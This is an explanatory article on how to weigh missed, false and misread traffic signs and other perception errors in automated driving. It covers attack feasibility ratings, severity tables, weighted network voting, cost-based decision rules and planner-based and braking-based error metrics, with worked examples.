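Exposure makes sense for hazards that occur by chance, such as rain or low sun. For deliberate attacks, the security standard ISO/SAE 21434 uses attack feasibility instead. Analysts rate the harm an attack could do, then how easy the attack is. One method rates ease by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment the attack requires. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union and Japan apply to new cars, requires carmakers to identify and manage such risks, and they commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this.

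An ordinary fake sign would get a high feasibility rating, because anyone can put one up in minutes without knowing anything about the car. A sticker that hides a sign needs more expertise and, as Wang and colleagues found, usually fails on a production car. False signs therefore rank higher when feasibility is counted, even if each one does less harm than a missed sign.

These ratings can change quickly. If someone publishes a printable pattern that works on a popular car, an attack that took an expert weeks may take a beginner an afternoon. The ratings also leave room for disagreement. *Secure Design of AEB in Accordance with ISO 21434*, a paper on emergency braking, notes that the standards leave the exact procedures and security mechanisms to the manufacturer. A carmaker might also overlook a sticker on a public sign in both the safety and the security analysis, because the sticker does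 not interfere with the car's electronics.

An attacker also chooses the place and time. In a hypothetical town, 90% of the junctions with stop signs have 20 crossing vehicles an hour, 9% have 200 and 1% have 1,000. A car that misses a sign at a random junction has about a 2.2% chance of meeting crossing traffic. If an attacker picks one of the busiest junctions, the chance rises to 43%, about 19 times the average. An attacker can also place a false sign where it is more dangerous, such as on a motorway with dense traffic. An average over normal driving therefore understates the harm from both kinds of attack.

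### Average harm or worst-case harm?

The case for using expected cost is that attackers don't cause most errors, and money spent defending against an unlikely attack can't be spent preventing common failures. Worst-case harm is also a poor way to rank errors, because almost any error could kill someone at some locations. A carmaker that considered only the worst case would have little reason to treat a missed stop sign as more urgent than a missed warning of a sharp bend.

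The argument for assuming the worst case is that nobody knows how likely an attack is. Van Eikema Hommes points out that people estimate the probability of rare events badly, and that without valid data the most cautious assumption is a probability of 100%. Severity alone then determines the rating, as it does in the aviation software standard DO-178C. Past experience is an even weaker guide to attacks than to other rare events, because attackers can respond to the design.

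The choice of criterion can change the threshold. In an invented example, successfully hiding a sign causes 10 units of harm and successfully creating a false one causes 4.

| Threshold | Hiding succeeds | False sign succeeds | Expected harm from hiding | Expected harm from false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 30% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 55% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 80% | 0.5 | 3.2 |

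If both attacks are equally likely, a threshold of 0.3 is best, with an average harm of 1.85 units compared with 2.1 at 0.5. But at 0.3, an attacker who knows the threshold would use a false sign and cause 3.2 units of harm. A threshold of 0.5 is the best choice against an attacker who picks the more harmful option, because it limits the expected harm to 2.2 units.

Such an attacker has to know how the car behaves. Carmakers do not publish their thresholds, but the attacker could test a car of the same model. A carmaker cannot choose a threshold for attacks alone, because the same threshold applies in ordinary driving. It could minimise the expected harm in ordinary driving and separately limit the harm from the worst plausible attack.

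### One attack that causes both errors

An experiment with a different sensor task shows why success rates alone are not enough to decide whether a missed sign is worse than a false one. Some experimental cars share sensor data so that each can see past obstacles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) describes how an attacker in one car can alter the shared data so that another vehicle seems slightly out of place. The attack shifts the vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame, but the victim car's software tracks the vehicle over time and may predict that it is about to change lanes.

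The attack was tested in a closed-loop simulation of cars with lidar, in which the victim car acted on what it perceived. One version of the attack made a vehicle in the next lane seem to move into the victim's path. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases and lost an average of 52% of its speed within a second. The other version made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane seem to be out of the way. In 4 of 10 cases, the victim braked late, less than 1.5 s from a collision instead of 2.6 s.

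The false braking looks more successful, but with so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if both attacks worked equally well. False braking was also probably less dangerous. The victim car slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h from about 22 km/h. A driver following one second behind would start with a gap of about 6 m and, with a reaction time of 1.5 s, would lose about 5 m of it if both cars slowed equally hard. By contrast, in the worst case of late braking, the victim car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 s from the stopped vehicle.

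The attacker had full knowledge of the perception network, and all the software was academic, so the results do not show how often either attack would work on a production car. The opportunities for the two attacks also differ, much as they do with signs. Zhang and colleagues found suitable vehicles for false braking in ordinary driving recordings, but causing late braking requires a vehicle that is already a danger to the victim. On a real road, an attacker would probably have many more chances to cause false braking, which is the less harmful error.

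## Can a table of severities score sign errors?

A severity table assigns a score to each pair of true sign and reported sign, so two systems that make the same number of errors can get different totals. But the published tables for traffic signs have some entries that are hard to defend, and they leave out missed and false signs.

### What accuracy and average precision leave out

Accuracy is the share of signs that a system reads correctly. In the invented drive described earlier, the system read 268 of 300 signs correctly, an accuracy of 89.3%. It read six of the 30 km/h limits as 80 km/h, but its accuracy would be the same if it had missed those six signs instead. The nine false signs do not affect accuracy, which is calculated only from real signs.

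Accuracy also implies a severity table, one in which all errors are equally severe. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes the error rate as the special case in which a correct answer has a cost of 0 and any wrong answer has a cost of 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects that in criminal sentencing, accuracy would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. According to that paper, accuracy is meaningful only if errors are about equally severe, class frequencies stay the same and people agree on the trade-off.

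Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision. For each sign type, they lower the confidence threshold and record the share of real signs found (recall) and the share of reports that are correct (precision). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that type, and the mean over all types is the final score. This measure counts missed and false signs but gives every type the same weight, so a detector that scores 0.95 on stop signs and 0.75 on slippery-road signs gets the same mean as one with the two scores swapped. It also averages over many thresholds, while a car usually uses only one.

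### Early weighted tables

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes multiplying each cell of the confusion matrix by a penalty. Its example table covers pedestrians, vehicles and background, and marks the penalties with plus signs. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets four plus signs, mistaking a vehicle for background gets three, and mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle gets two. The other errors get one each. Because the table includes background as a class, it covers missed and false objects as well as misread ones. However, it contains no traffic signs and gives no numerical value for a plus sign.

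*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied tables of severities to attacks. Its training method concentrates on harmful misreadings instead of defending equally against all of them.

### Severity levels 0, 1 and 2

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) filled in a complete table for traffic signs in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. They started from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list and rank the ways a system can fail. The method normally multiplies a failure's probability, its severity and the difficulty of detecting it in time. Gao and colleagues dropped the detection factor because a car reads signs in real time. Their worksheet lists eight kinds of failure, including no output and late output, but they scored only misread signs.

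They gave each possible misreading one of three levels:

- **Level 0** poses no danger, such as reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign. It scores 0.
- **Level 1** has a minor effect and is unlikely to cause an accident. It scores 1.
- **Level 2** may cause a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80. It scores 10.

The risk is the sum, over all pairs of signs, of the severity score times the share of test images with that error. The safety score is then

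safety score = 1 / (1 + risk)

The main test used 6,315 images from a German collection of 43 sign types. AlexNet, the oldest of three networks in the study, made 45 severe errors and 155 minor ones. With a weight of 10 for severe errors and 1 for minor ones, its risk is (45 · 10 + 155 · 1) / 6,315 = 0.0958, and its safety score is 1 / (1 + 0.0958), or 91.26%.

This percentage is not the share of readings that are safe. If every reading were a severe error, the risk would be 10 and the score would still be 9%. The formula also makes large differences in risk look small. EfficientNetB0, the best of the three networks, had a third of AlexNet's risk, but its safety score was just six percentage points higher.

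### Three networks and a vote

Gao and colleagues also used the risk scores to combine AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 into one system. They measured each network's risk on a separate set of 6,315 images and gave each network a weight inversely proportional to its risk. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0.

In hard voting, each network votes for one sign. With these weights, EfficientNetB0 has more than half the total and always outvotes the other two, so hard voting is pointless. In soft voting, the system adds up the networks' probabilities for each sign. Suppose the sign is a speed limit of 30, and the networks give the following probabilities.

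| Network | Limit 30 | Limit 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 60% | 40% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55% | 45% |
| **Simple average** | **42%** | **58%** |
| **Weighted average** | **51%** | **49%** |

A simple average repeats AlexNet's confident error, while the weighted average gives the correct limit. The next table shows the results on the test images, with safety scores recalculated from the published counts.

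| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 | 91.3% |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 | 96.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 97.0% |
| Simple soft voting | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 97.1% |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.9% |
| Soft voting, weights from GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.3% |

The table omits the two hard voting methods because their published scores do not match their error counts. For the last row, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the severity table and the networks' errors and asked it to choose the weights. Those weights gave slightly higher accuracy than weighted soft voting but a larger number of both severe and minor errors.

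Weighted soft voting made only six fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 alone across 6,315 images. The difference shrank to two (14 against 16) when the researchers split the test images differently.

### A ranking that changes under attack

The severity table made a larger difference when Gao and colleagues attacked the networks. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. At strength 0.03, this limit is normally 3% of the range of pixel values. The attack changes digital images, so it does not show how a printed sticker would affect the networks.

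| System, attacked with PGD at strength 0.03 | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.90% | 539 | 2,053 | 45.9% |
| VGG16 | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 | 64.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 | 70.2% |
| Majority voting | 61.74% | 338 | 1,646 | 55.7% |
| Weighted soft voting | 62.20% | 48 | 1,308 | 77.9% |

VGG16 is more accurate than EfficientNetB0 but makes 65% more severe errors. On a second collection of signs, called ArTS, EfficientNetB0 was more accurate under the same attack (92.14% against 90.24%) but made more severe errors (40 against 26). Neither network is safer in general, and on both collections, someone who chose by accuracy would pick the network that the table rates as more dangerous.

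Majority voting was more accurate than either of these networks but made far more severe errors than both. This may be partly because, when all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of them. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* mentions a cost table with an extra entry for "unknown", which would let a tester score such cases separately instead of forcing a guess.

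These figures may overstate the gain from voting under attack. Before the attack, hard weighted voting had exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0, as expected if that network outvotes the others. Under attack, the voting system made 62 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 118. The two were therefore probably tested on different altered images, and the voting system's may have been easier.

### Which entries are hard to defend?

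*Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, a workshop paper by Gao, Wen and Machida (2024), contains the complete table for the German signs. Several entries for priority signs look wrong.

| True sign | Reported sign | Level | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Danger | 0 | Slow down but not stop |
| Stop | Go straight | 0 | Drive straight across |
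| Stop | Priority road | 1 | Expect crossing traffic to wait |
| Give way | Priority road | 0 | Expect crossing traffic to wait |

In all four cases, the car may enter a junction when another vehicle has priority, much as if it had missed the sign. Yet three of these errors score zero in the table, and the fourth scores the same as a harmless mix-up over a speed limit. The zeros also matter if engineers use the table to train a defence. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a zero means that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that error. A network trained with this table would therefore get no special protection against an attack that makes a stop sign read as "danger".

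The eight speed limits in the table form 28 pairs, and 25 of these have the same severity level whether the limit is read too high or too low. Reading 60 as 80 and reading 80 as 60 both get level 1, although injury data suggest that driving too fast is far more dangerous than driving too slowly. The exceptions are 30 and 50, 50 and 70, and 50 and 80, where reading the limit too high gets level 2 and reading it too low gets level 1. Equal levels make more sense for a pair such as 20 and 120, because a car that brakes to 20 km/h on a motorway is also a serious danger.

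The table has no "no sign" row or column, which is its largest gap. Every test image shows a sign, and the network always names one, so missed and false signs cannot occur. If someone used the table to score a complete system, an attack that hid every stop sign would not raise the calculated risk. The table from 2018 had already avoided this by including background.

Some researchers doubt that misread signs are worth grading. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) sorts objects by their legal meaning and concludes that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a breach of the rules. It counts all of these as critical. This would correct the entries for stop signs, but it would also treat many errors that rarely hurt anyone as equally urgent. A table has to make clear whether it measures breaches of the rules or injuries.

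### How much depends on the factor of ten?

Gao and colleagues chose the factor of ten to penalise severe errors more heavily, and did not derive it from crash data. Let k be the score of a severe error. In the test without an attack, EfficientNetB0 totals 17k + 27 points and simple soft voting totals 14k + 47. These totals are equal when k is about 6.7.

| Score of a severe error | EfficientNetB0 | Simple soft voting | Safer by the score |
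|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 98.2% | EfficientNetB0 |
| 10 | 97.0% | 97.1% | Simple soft voting |
| 100 | 78.5% | 81.4% | Simple soft voting |

The choice of test images matters as much as the factor. With the second split, EfficientNetB0 made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, while simple soft voting made 15 severe and 52 minor ones. The break-even factor rises to 27, so EfficientNetB0 now ranks as safer at a factor of ten. When two systems differ by only a few severe errors, neither their scores nor their ranking means much.

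On the German signs under attack, EfficientNetB0 ranks ahead of VGG16 whatever factor is used to weight severe errors against minor ones, because it made fewer of both. Its accuracy was lower only because it made more level 0 errors, about 1,200 compared with about 1,000 for VGG16. The ranking therefore assumes that level 0 errors are harmless. If each one counted as minor, EfficientNetB0 would still be safer as long as a severe error counted for more than about two minor ones.

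Crash data could replace the factor of ten for some pairs. Under the Exponential Model for injury crashes, reading 50 as 80 (a level 2 error) adds about six times as much risk as reading 60 as 70 (level 1), so a factor of six would fit this comparison better. Reading 60 as 120 is also a level 2 error, but it would add about 43 times as much risk as reading 60 as 70. The figure of 43 is rough because the model was not built for such a large jump, but a single score for all severe errors clearly hides large differences between them.

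### Costs in euros and the worst cases

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) puts the costs of errors in euros and applies them to every sign as it is being classified. When a network is uncertain between two signs, it can output the one that would do less harm if it were wrong. In the voting system, the severity table affects only how much weight each network gets.

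Their measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share ε of cases. With ε = 0.1, it is the average over the worst tenth. To calculate it for a label, the software lists what that label would cost if each of the other signs were the true one, and sorts these costs from highest to lowest. It then adds up cost times probability until the probabilities reach ε, counting only part of the last case if necessary:

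CVaR = (c₁·p₁ + c₂·p₂ + … + cᵥ·pᵥ + cᵥ₊₁·(ε − p₁ − … − pᵥ)) / ε

The software estimates the probabilities from several noisy images taken in a short interval. It fits a statistical distribution to the network's outputs and calculates how often each label would rank first. As the car approaches, it averages the risk over successive intervals, giving recent ones more weight. It chooses the label with the lowest risk once that risk falls below a set limit, such as €10,000. A lower limit makes the car wait longer for a clear view, which leaves less distance for braking.

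This example uses three signs and invented costs in thousands of euros. The network gives a probability of 8% to a stop sign, 72% to a speed limit of 80 and 20% to a roadworks warning.

| | True sign: stop (8%) | True sign: limit 80 (72%) | True sign: roadworks (20%) | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report stop | 0 | 40 | 30 | 34.8 | **40** |
| Report limit 80 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 26 | 170 |
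| Report roadworks | 60 | 5 | 0 | **8.4** | 49 |

If the car reports a limit of 80, the worst tenth consists of the 8% of cases in which the sign is a stop sign and another 2% in which it is a roadworks sign. The CVaR is (200 · 0.08 + 50 · 0.02) / 0.1 = 170, or €170,000.

The limit of 80 is the most probable label, roadworks has the lowest average cost, and stop has the lowest CVaR. A car that minimises CVaR would therefore stop, even though the network gives a stop sign a probability of only 8%. The choice of ε can matter as much as the costs. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the CVaR for roadworks to about 34, and the car would then report roadworks.

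Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten German sign types, with random noise and low resolution to imitate a distant view. The car chose the right action nearly 20% more often than when it used the most probable label. With poor images, it often chose the construction sign, which is sensible because the resulting action is to drive slowly and carefully.

The method offers much less protection against an attack. If a sticker makes the network read a stop sign as a limit of 80 in every frame and with high confidence, the calculated probability of a stop sign is close to zero, and so is the calculated risk of reporting the limit. CVaR helps when the network's confidence is low, but a good adversarial pattern keeps it high. The method may also make false signs easier to create. In the example, the car stops if a poster gives the stop sign a probability of only 8%. An attacker who knows the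 cost table can look for such openings, so *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) includes the table in what a white-box attacker may know.

### Where do the euro figures come from?

Liu and colleagues based their costs on a 2010 study of how traffic violations affect the cost of accidents with victims. Such costs apply once an accident has happened and leave out the chance that running a stop sign leads to one, which depends heavily on the traffic. This may be why all the costs, apart from two zeros and one entry of €500,000, lie between €30,000 and €258,000, a much narrower range than the differences in risk between sign errors would suggest. The table also has only one speed limit sign, so it cannot score reading 50 as 80 differently from reading 80 as 50.

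It is unclear whether the table's rows are the true signs or the reported signs. By the paper's definition they are the true signs, so reading a speed limit as a stop sign costs €103,000 and reading it as a construction sign costs €121,000. But according to the text, the stop sign error should be the more expensive one. That fits only if the rows are the reported signs, which makes the costs €135,000 and €102,000 respectively. Both conventions are in use. Gao and colleagues put the true sign in the rows, while *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* puts it in the columns, and a reader who assumes the wrong convention would confuse the cost of running a stop sign with the cost of stopping unnecessarily.

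### Who should set the costs?

Liu and colleagues let the user of their method set the costs. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) gives that decision to the carmaker. The profile applies a framework from the US standards institute NIST to cars at automation level 3 and above. Management decides how much risk the company will accept. A risk specialist records that limit and keeps a register of risks, with contributions from engineers, testers and others.

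Carmakers know their systems best, but they don't bear all of the harm from sign errors. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* defines cost as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model. By that definition, a pedestrian's injury counts only to the extent that the carmaker has to pay for it or loses customers. A false stop that annoys the buyer might then outweigh a missed stop sign that endangers someone else. A regulator would be better placed to set a minimum cost for errors that endanger other road users, and carmakers could add their own costs for comfort and delay.

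No single source of data covers the whole table. Injury studies can provide severities for misread speed limits. For stop and yield signs, a regulator would need traffic counts or simulations as well as crash records. Confusions between warning signs probably cause crashes so rarely that experts would have to estimate their severity. Several groups could fill in the table independently to find the entries they disagree on.

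Publishing the table and the test results would let others check these choices. In a survey by Carlton and Eshete, 56.6% of respondents said that seeing test data would make them more comfortable with the technology, and 64.2% wanted to understand all of its risks. The full confusion matrix is the most useful thing to publish. With the error counts from Gao and colleagues, readers can replace the factor of ten, but they can't find out how many stop signs the networks read as "danger" or recalculate the scores with that error counted as severe.

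## Can the weights come from what the vehicle would do?

A severity table gives every missed stop sign the same score, even if the car detects one in time to stop and never detects another. Researchers have tried to replace such fixed scores by calculating how an error changes the car's plan or how hard the car then has to brake. Nearly all of these measures are for obstacles such as cars and pedestrians. A tester applying them to signs has to add the position of the stop line, the duty to stop even on an empty road, and the continued effect of a speed limit after the car has passed the sign.

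### How much does the plan change?

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million car trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The network predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds, as a probability for each 30 cm square of the area around it. PKL compares its prediction for the true scene with its prediction for the scene as the detector reports it:

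PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position, and the sum runs over the moments in the next four seconds. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the average of log(P/Q), weighted by P. A perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

In tests on nuScenes, missing a vehicle raised PKL more if the vehicle was close or fast. False objects raised it most when they were on the car's likely path. The worst error by this measure, from one of the best detectors of the time, was a false vehicle directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop.

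Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed. They added artificial errors to 75 scenes, choosing pairs of error sets that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite orders of danger. Online workers chose the same set as PKL in 79% of 730 responses. But some workers' comments described collisions, which suggests that these workers had not understood what a false or missed detection was. Agreement with untrained viewers is also much weaker evidence than agreement with crash data.

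The published version of PKL would give a missed stop sign a score of zero. The planner's map contains pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks, but no signs or stop lines, so removing a sign cannot change the plan. If a tester added stop lines and retrained the network, it might still learn from the crossings alone that cars slow down at junctions, and the sign would then make little difference. The four-second plan is also too short for a speed limit, which may apply for several kilometres.

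### A changed plan is not always a worse one

PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change does harm. Suppose the planner assigns a 95% probability to stopping when it receives a stop sign and 5% when it does not. A missed sign changes the probability of stopping from 95% to 5%, and a false sign changes it from 5% to 95%. The divergence in both cases is 0.95·ln(19) − 0.05·ln(19), or about 2.65, so PKL scores running a stop sign the same as stopping for no reason.

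Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, made this objection using traffic cones as examples. A wide detour around a false cone changes the car's path a lot but does little harm, while a slight swerve into a real cone changes the path much less and has a worse result. If the car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, switching sides changes its path a lot without making the outcome worse.

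Their own measure, TIP, uses the planner's utility function, which gives each possible action a value for safety, comfort, progress and obeying traffic rules. Let a* be the best action in the true scene and a any other action:

TIP = min over a of { [U_detected(a*) − U_detected(a)] − [U_true(a*) − U_true(a)] }

Each term in square brackets is the planner's preference for the right action over another one. TIP is the largest drop in that preference caused by the error, or zero if the error does not weaken the preference.

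In one of Li and Yang's cases, a false object caused braking so abrupt that the deceleration changed by 76 m/s² per second, when a typical limit is about 1 m/s² per second. The PKL score for this case indicated a mild change. Li and Yang also followed a detector through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither TIP nor PKL improved much after the seventh round, so the later gains in detection may have improved driving very little.

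In another example, a car travels at 14 m/s, brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop. Under TIP, the worst error is missing a stationary obstacle at 30 m, because the car would hit a nearer one even if it detected it. For similar reasons, SysAdv's designers ignored distances at which a car can no longer stop. But detecting the obstacle at 20 m would still cut the impact speed from 50 to roughly 30 km/h, and a utility function that treats all collisions alike leaves out this benefit.

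Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors. They agreed with TIP over NDS 82% of the time and with TIP over PKL 61% of the time. The 61% is modestly above the 50% that guessing would give.

For a simple choice between stopping and driving on, TIP has the same weakness as PKL. These utilities are invented.

| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| There is a stop sign | −1 | −20 |
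| There is no stop sign | −5 | 0 |

When the car misses the sign, its preference for stopping falls from 19 to −5, so TIP is −24. When it detects a false sign, its preference for driving on falls from 5 to −19, so TIP is again −24. The two scores are equal for any choice of numbers, as long as the planner has only two options and treats its perception as certain.

A tester can separate the two errors by using only the row that describes the true scene. A missed sign then gets a weight of 19, the difference between −1 and −20, and a false sign gets a weight of 5. Unlike TIP, this calculation leaves out errors that nearly change the plan. It also depends on the −20 in the table, which means someone has to decide how bad it is to run a stop sign, just as in a severity matrix. That decision is harder for outsiders to find in a planner's code than in a published table.

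### Braking for nothing and braking too late

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, need no planner. They calculate braking from speeds and distances, with a separate measure for each kind of error. If a car travels at speed v towards an object at distance R that moves at speed u, and the reaction time is t, the car has to brake at

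a = (v − u)² / (2(R − (v − u)·t))

For a stationary object, this is the formula for required deceleration at a stop line.

**False speed reduction (FSR)** applies to false objects. It is the duration of the error multiplied by the average required deceleration:

FSR = (number of frames · time per frame) · average a

**Maximum deceleration rate (MDR)** applies to missed objects. It is the highest braking rate that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss:

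MDR = max a

The calculation for missed objects also accounts for the object's own acceleration. The measure has a maximum of 10 m/s², about the highest acceleration a car can achieve.

One false vehicle in the recordings stayed about 20 to 25 m ahead of a car for 19 s. It never required more than gentle braking of 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. A measure based on single frames would have missed how long the disturbance lasted.

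Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. They called a missed object critical if its MDR was at least 4 m/s², and a false one critical if its FSR was at least 2.5 m/s. They report in their summary that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds, but by the counts in their results, 68% to 81% of missed objects and 87% to nearly 100% of false ones did.

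Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too. The software first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but it ignores lanes and kerbs. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path, and their median distance to the side was more than 20 m. The check let through 98% of missed objects and 93% of false ones, while a stricter check let through 2% and 1%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the filter, and Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a car as safe.

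The measures can still change a ranking. On nuScenes, the system CenterPoint reported more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its total FSR was a third lower because its false cars did not last as long. BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar, had by far the lowest total FSR for cars and the highest total MDR. It caused the least needless braking but the most late braking, so choosing between the systems requires a way to weigh one kind of error against the other. All three ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, and a higher threshold would have changed both totals.

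### The same measures for a stop sign

A stop sign stands beside the road, out of the car's path, so the tester has to place an imaginary obstacle at the stop line. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) similarly gave its planner each stop sign as a box there. The tester has to remove the obstacle once the car has stopped, because the law then allows the car to continue.

The table applies both measures to a car at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s. The last column uses Kaul and colleagues' levels. The highest level, "imminent", applies above 6 m/s² for missed objects and above 5 m/s for false ones.

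| Error | Measure | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign missed until 35 m | MDR | 3.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| Real sign missed until 25 m | MDR | 5.5 m/s² | Critical |
| Real sign missed until 20 m | MDR | 7.3 m/s² | Imminent |
| Real sign never detected | MDR | 10 m/s² | Imminent |
| False sign from 60 m, lasting 1 s | FSR | 2.3 m/s | Moderate |
| False sign from 30 m, lasting 0.5 s | FSR | 2.5 m/s | Critical |
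| False sign from 30 m, lasting 1 s | FSR | 6.4 m/s | Imminent |

MDR separates early detection from late detection, which a simple count of missed signs does not. But it gives a sign that the car detects at 15 m the same maximum value, 10 m/s², as a sign it never detects. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² would cross the line at 36 km/h after the late detection and at 54 km/h if it never detected the sign, so the speed at the line would be a useful third measure. At a stop line, MDR measures the braking needed to obey the law rather than to avoid a collision with an obstacle, so its value is the same whether the junction is empty or full of traffic.

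Speed limits need a further change because their effect lasts. Suppose a car at 80 km/h misses a 50 km/h sign. If it had first noticed the sign 50 m away, it would have had to brake at about 3.5 m/s² to reach 50 km/h in time, which counts as moderate. Once the car has passed the sign, there is no distance left to put into the formula, but the car may drive 30 km/h too fast for the next kilometre. The tester therefore has to record the excess speed until the car reads a correct limit. If the car instead reads a false limit of 50 km/h, it slows by 30 km/h once, then takes 27 s longer over each kilometre and obstructs the traffic behind it.

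### Why lost speed and peak braking do not add up

FSR is a loss of speed and MDR is a braking rate, so their sum depends on the units. Suppose one system has an FSR of 2 m/s and an MDR of 6 m/s², and another has 5 m/s and 2 m/s². The sums are 8 and 7, so the second system looks better. If the tester gives FSR in km/h, the sums become 13.2 and 20, and the first looks better.

Duration also affects the measures differently. FSR doubles if a false sign that calls for steady braking lasts twice as long, but hiding a missed sign for twice as long changes MDR only if the most demanding moment gets worse.

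Neither measure includes the other road users who would be hurt. Lost speed does help estimate the danger to the car behind. If its driver reacts after 1.5 s, a false sign that slows the vehicle by 6.4 m/s shortens the gap by about 10 m, which is harmless if the gap was 15 m but dangerous if it was 8 m. The danger of a missed stop sign depends on the crossing traffic. To add the two errors, a tester would have to convert each into expected harm using local traffic data.

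### Do recorded drives predict real driving?

PKL, TIP, FSR and MDR are all open-loop measures. Hoss and colleagues define an open-loop test as one in which the movements of all road users are given in advance and the tester examines only how the system perceives them. The recorded car drives as it did on the day, whatever the detector outputs. One odd result is that the largest FSR in Kaul and colleagues' data is 200 m/s (720 km/h), because the formula keeps adding the braking that a car would need if it had not already slowed down.

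In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its errors and the scene responds. If the car brakes for a false sign, the next camera image shows the sign from a slower car, and the driver behind may brake or hit the car. If the car detects a hidden sign late, it may still stop.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. They ran each of 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes and compared the driving results with several scores. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations, so 1 would mean perfect prediction.

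| Open-loop score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift of the path's last point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two scores based on the planner predicted collisions less well than ordinary detection scores, which supports Li and Yang's point that a large change of plan need not be a bad one. Average precision with more weight on nearby objects predicted collisions best, at 0.96. But the study tested simple shifts of the path rather than PKL or TIP, and with only 16 detectors, the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also gave the car the state of the traffic lights directly and measured only how well it detected other road users, so it does not show which score would work best for signs.

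### The CARLA driving score

Schreier and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator whose public leaderboard ranks driving software. The leaderboard's driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.8 for each stop sign the car runs, 0.7 for each red light it runs, 0.6 for each vehicle it hits and 0.5 for each pedestrian it hits.

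This formula had a flaw that matters for false signs, because it could reward a car for stopping and never moving again. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed why. If each kilometre multiplies the penalty factor by I on average, a car that completes a fraction x of a route of length L can expect a score of

100 · x · I^(L·x)

With their estimates of L = 10.3 km and I = 0.43, the best strategy was to stop after about 1.2 km. On one set of long routes, their software scored 5.1 when it stopped early and 0.96 when it kept going.

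CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to end this strategy. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now

P = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient · number of infractions)

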